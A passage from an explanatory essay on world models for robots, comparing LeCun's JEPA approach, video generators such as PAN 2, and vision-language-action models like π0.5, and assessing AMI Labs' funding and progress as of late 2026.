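This is good evidence that a planner that has to imagine thousands of outcomes shouldn't generate a picture for each one, but weaker evidence that generating video teaches a network less about the world. Assran's team believed that nobody had tried to control a robot with Cosmos before, and Cosmos had fewer possible actions to choose from because it was slow. NVIDIA has since released newer versions.

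Generated worlds have another use that doesn't require speed. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5* says they matter to robotics mainly as a cheap and plentiful source of training data. A developer can generate thousands of kitchens and let a simulated robot practise in them without breaking real dishes. But the robot will also learn the generator's mistakes. If generated cups never slip, for example, it won't learn to hold them firmly.

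The two approaches have started to converge. PAN 2, which the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released in November 2026, predicts a change in an internal description and then turns the result into video. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) says this lets people compare a prediction with what happened. This addresses a weakness of JEPA, which measures its errors only in descriptions it has learned. If its encoder leaves out the crack in a plate, no prediction about the crack will ever count as wrong. A video model has to draw the plate, so a person can see that the crack is missing. Zhang and colleagues added a decoder to turn H-JEPA's descriptions back into pictures, but only for illustration.

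Both sides of the argument have commercial interests. Pascale Fung of AMI, LeCun's company, told a machine-learning conference in July that JEPA has a structural advantage over generative models, according to Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*. Runway, which sells video generators, is betting on the opposite view. In the sponsored essay *Runway*, Germanidis, one of the company's two chief executives, says robot data is scarce while video is practically infinite. In September the company released Praxis-1, a robot model that starts from its video generator. The essay gives no success rates for the model.

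### Robots that start from language

The third approach, the vision-language-action model, most directly challenges LeCun. Developers take a model that already handles text and pictures and train it on many recordings of robots doing tasks, so that it outputs the robot's next movements. The robot can then follow a spoken instruction, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC needs a picture of the goal, which Assran's team lists as a limitation.

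In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence reported that a model of this type, π0.5, could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data. This is the company's own claim, and the model sometimes failed. A healthy adult could do nearly all of these chores, so a robot that regularly fails at them is well short of the human score. But the demonstration is closer to LeCun's dishwasher than anything a JEPA system has done, since V-JEPA 2-AC moved cups and boxes on a table. V-JEPA 2-AC has the better claim to data efficiency, because it learned to move objects from fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings.

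In January 2026, LeCun argued in Davos that neither language models nor robot models built on them are adequate for physical intelligence, according to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026). In his April slides, he asks why such systems need to imitate enormous numbers of examples and why they can't solve a new problem the first time by searching for a solution. These criticisms are fair, but V-JEPA 2-AC also needed a million hours of video before it could search for solutions.

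The two approaches may be combined in the same robot. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) argues in its full title that vision-language-action models need features from a network trained to predict video. In a combined system, a language model could interpret the instruction and choose the subtasks, while a JEPA model predicted the effect of each movement. LeCun would probably consider this another stopgap, but it would supply the component he says is missing.

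Video also leaves out touch, which lets a person feel a cup begin to slip before seeing it. *Touch-JEPA* (2026) tries to learn about touch mostly from video of hands handling objects, with only a small amount of data from touch sensors. Its premise is that touch-sensor data is scarce, and that scarcity may prove as great an obstacle as the shortage of robot recordings.

### AMI Labs

LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), aims to turn this research into products. Sacra's *AMI Labs* reports that the company announced a first funding round of $1.03 billion on 10 March 2026, which valued it at about $4.5 billion. The investors include NVIDIA, Samsung, Toyota's venture fund and Jeff Bezos's investment firm. The company is based in Paris, and its chief executive is Alex LeBrun.

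It has little to offer customers so far. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, describes it in October as building world models for industry, with its first industrial product still coming soon. VentureBeat mentions a partnership with Nabla, a healthcare company, to simulate the complicated operations of hospitals and clinics. This is a surprising first application because the main argument for the design concerns vision, while much of what hospitals record about their operations is text and numbers.

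*World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (ClawBeat, 2026), a summary of a September TechCrunch article, names AMI as the leading example of this secrecy. The criticism is only partly fair, because AMI researchers published H-JEPA and its code in early October. H-JEPA's tests on simulated ants and blocks show that the basic idea works at a small scale, but not how well it works for an industrial customer.

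A billion dollars is a small sum next to what the largest AI companies spend, and AMI had announced its funding only about nine months before December 2026, so its lack of a product by then isn't evidence against LeCun. But he published the plan in 2022 and had Meta's resources for the next three years. By the end of that time JEPA systems could move cups, and language models, which had been at the level of GPT-3.5 in 2022, could solve research problems.

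### Progress without the missing component

This difference in pace is the main reply to LeCun. Language-based systems have kept improving at reasoning, long tasks and unfamiliar games without a world model learned from video. LeCun argued in 2024 that reasoning and planning in general require such a model. If he were right, these systems should have stalled.

LeCun's answer is that these successes all involve discrete symbols. In April he told an audience at Brown University that systems which manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He wrote in his slides for that lecture that the real world is messy and language is simple. The evidence fits this description well, since proofs, PDDL files and ARC-AGI-3 boards all consist of discrete symbols and none of them involves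 messy physical objects.

But this defence narrows the original claim, which made no exception for symbols. If planning several hundred steps with blocks or finding a proof is possible without a world model learned from the senses, then physical work requires such a model but intelligence in general may not. Much valuable work, including AI research, consists largely of manipulating symbols.

The word "only" in LeCun's answer is also too strong. Leading language models accept pictures and video, which developers convert into tokens, and models like π0.5 output movements. But language-based systems are much weaker in these areas. Vincent Mitchell of General Intuition told ETN in November that AI already surpasses people at many digital tasks, but that robots still have difficulty handling objects and reacting to changes. He sells models for robots and games, so he has reason to stress the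 gap, but the video tests of 2025 also suggest one.

The evidence therefore supports LeCun's account of the problem better than it supports his solution. Machines' poor performance on physical tasks doesn't show that JEPA will improve it. The direct evidence for JEPA is a few hundred attempts with robot arms, a set of simulations, and some tests of video understanding in which it beat models of similar size. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (June 2026) reported that even recent papers from LeCun's own circle showed current JEPA models to be brittle.

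A robot that clears the table and fills the dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen, on the first request, would be better evidence than another benchmark on whether robots need a learned world model. If its controller came from a language model and had no part trained to predict the results of its movements, LeCun would be wrong that this component is necessary. If it planned with a JEPA model while its rivals still needed thousands of demonstrations, he would be proved right. Mitchell expects neither result soon. He thinks the next few years will bring thousands of kinds of robot, each designed for a narrow task, and a robot trained for one particular kitchen wouldn't settle the question.
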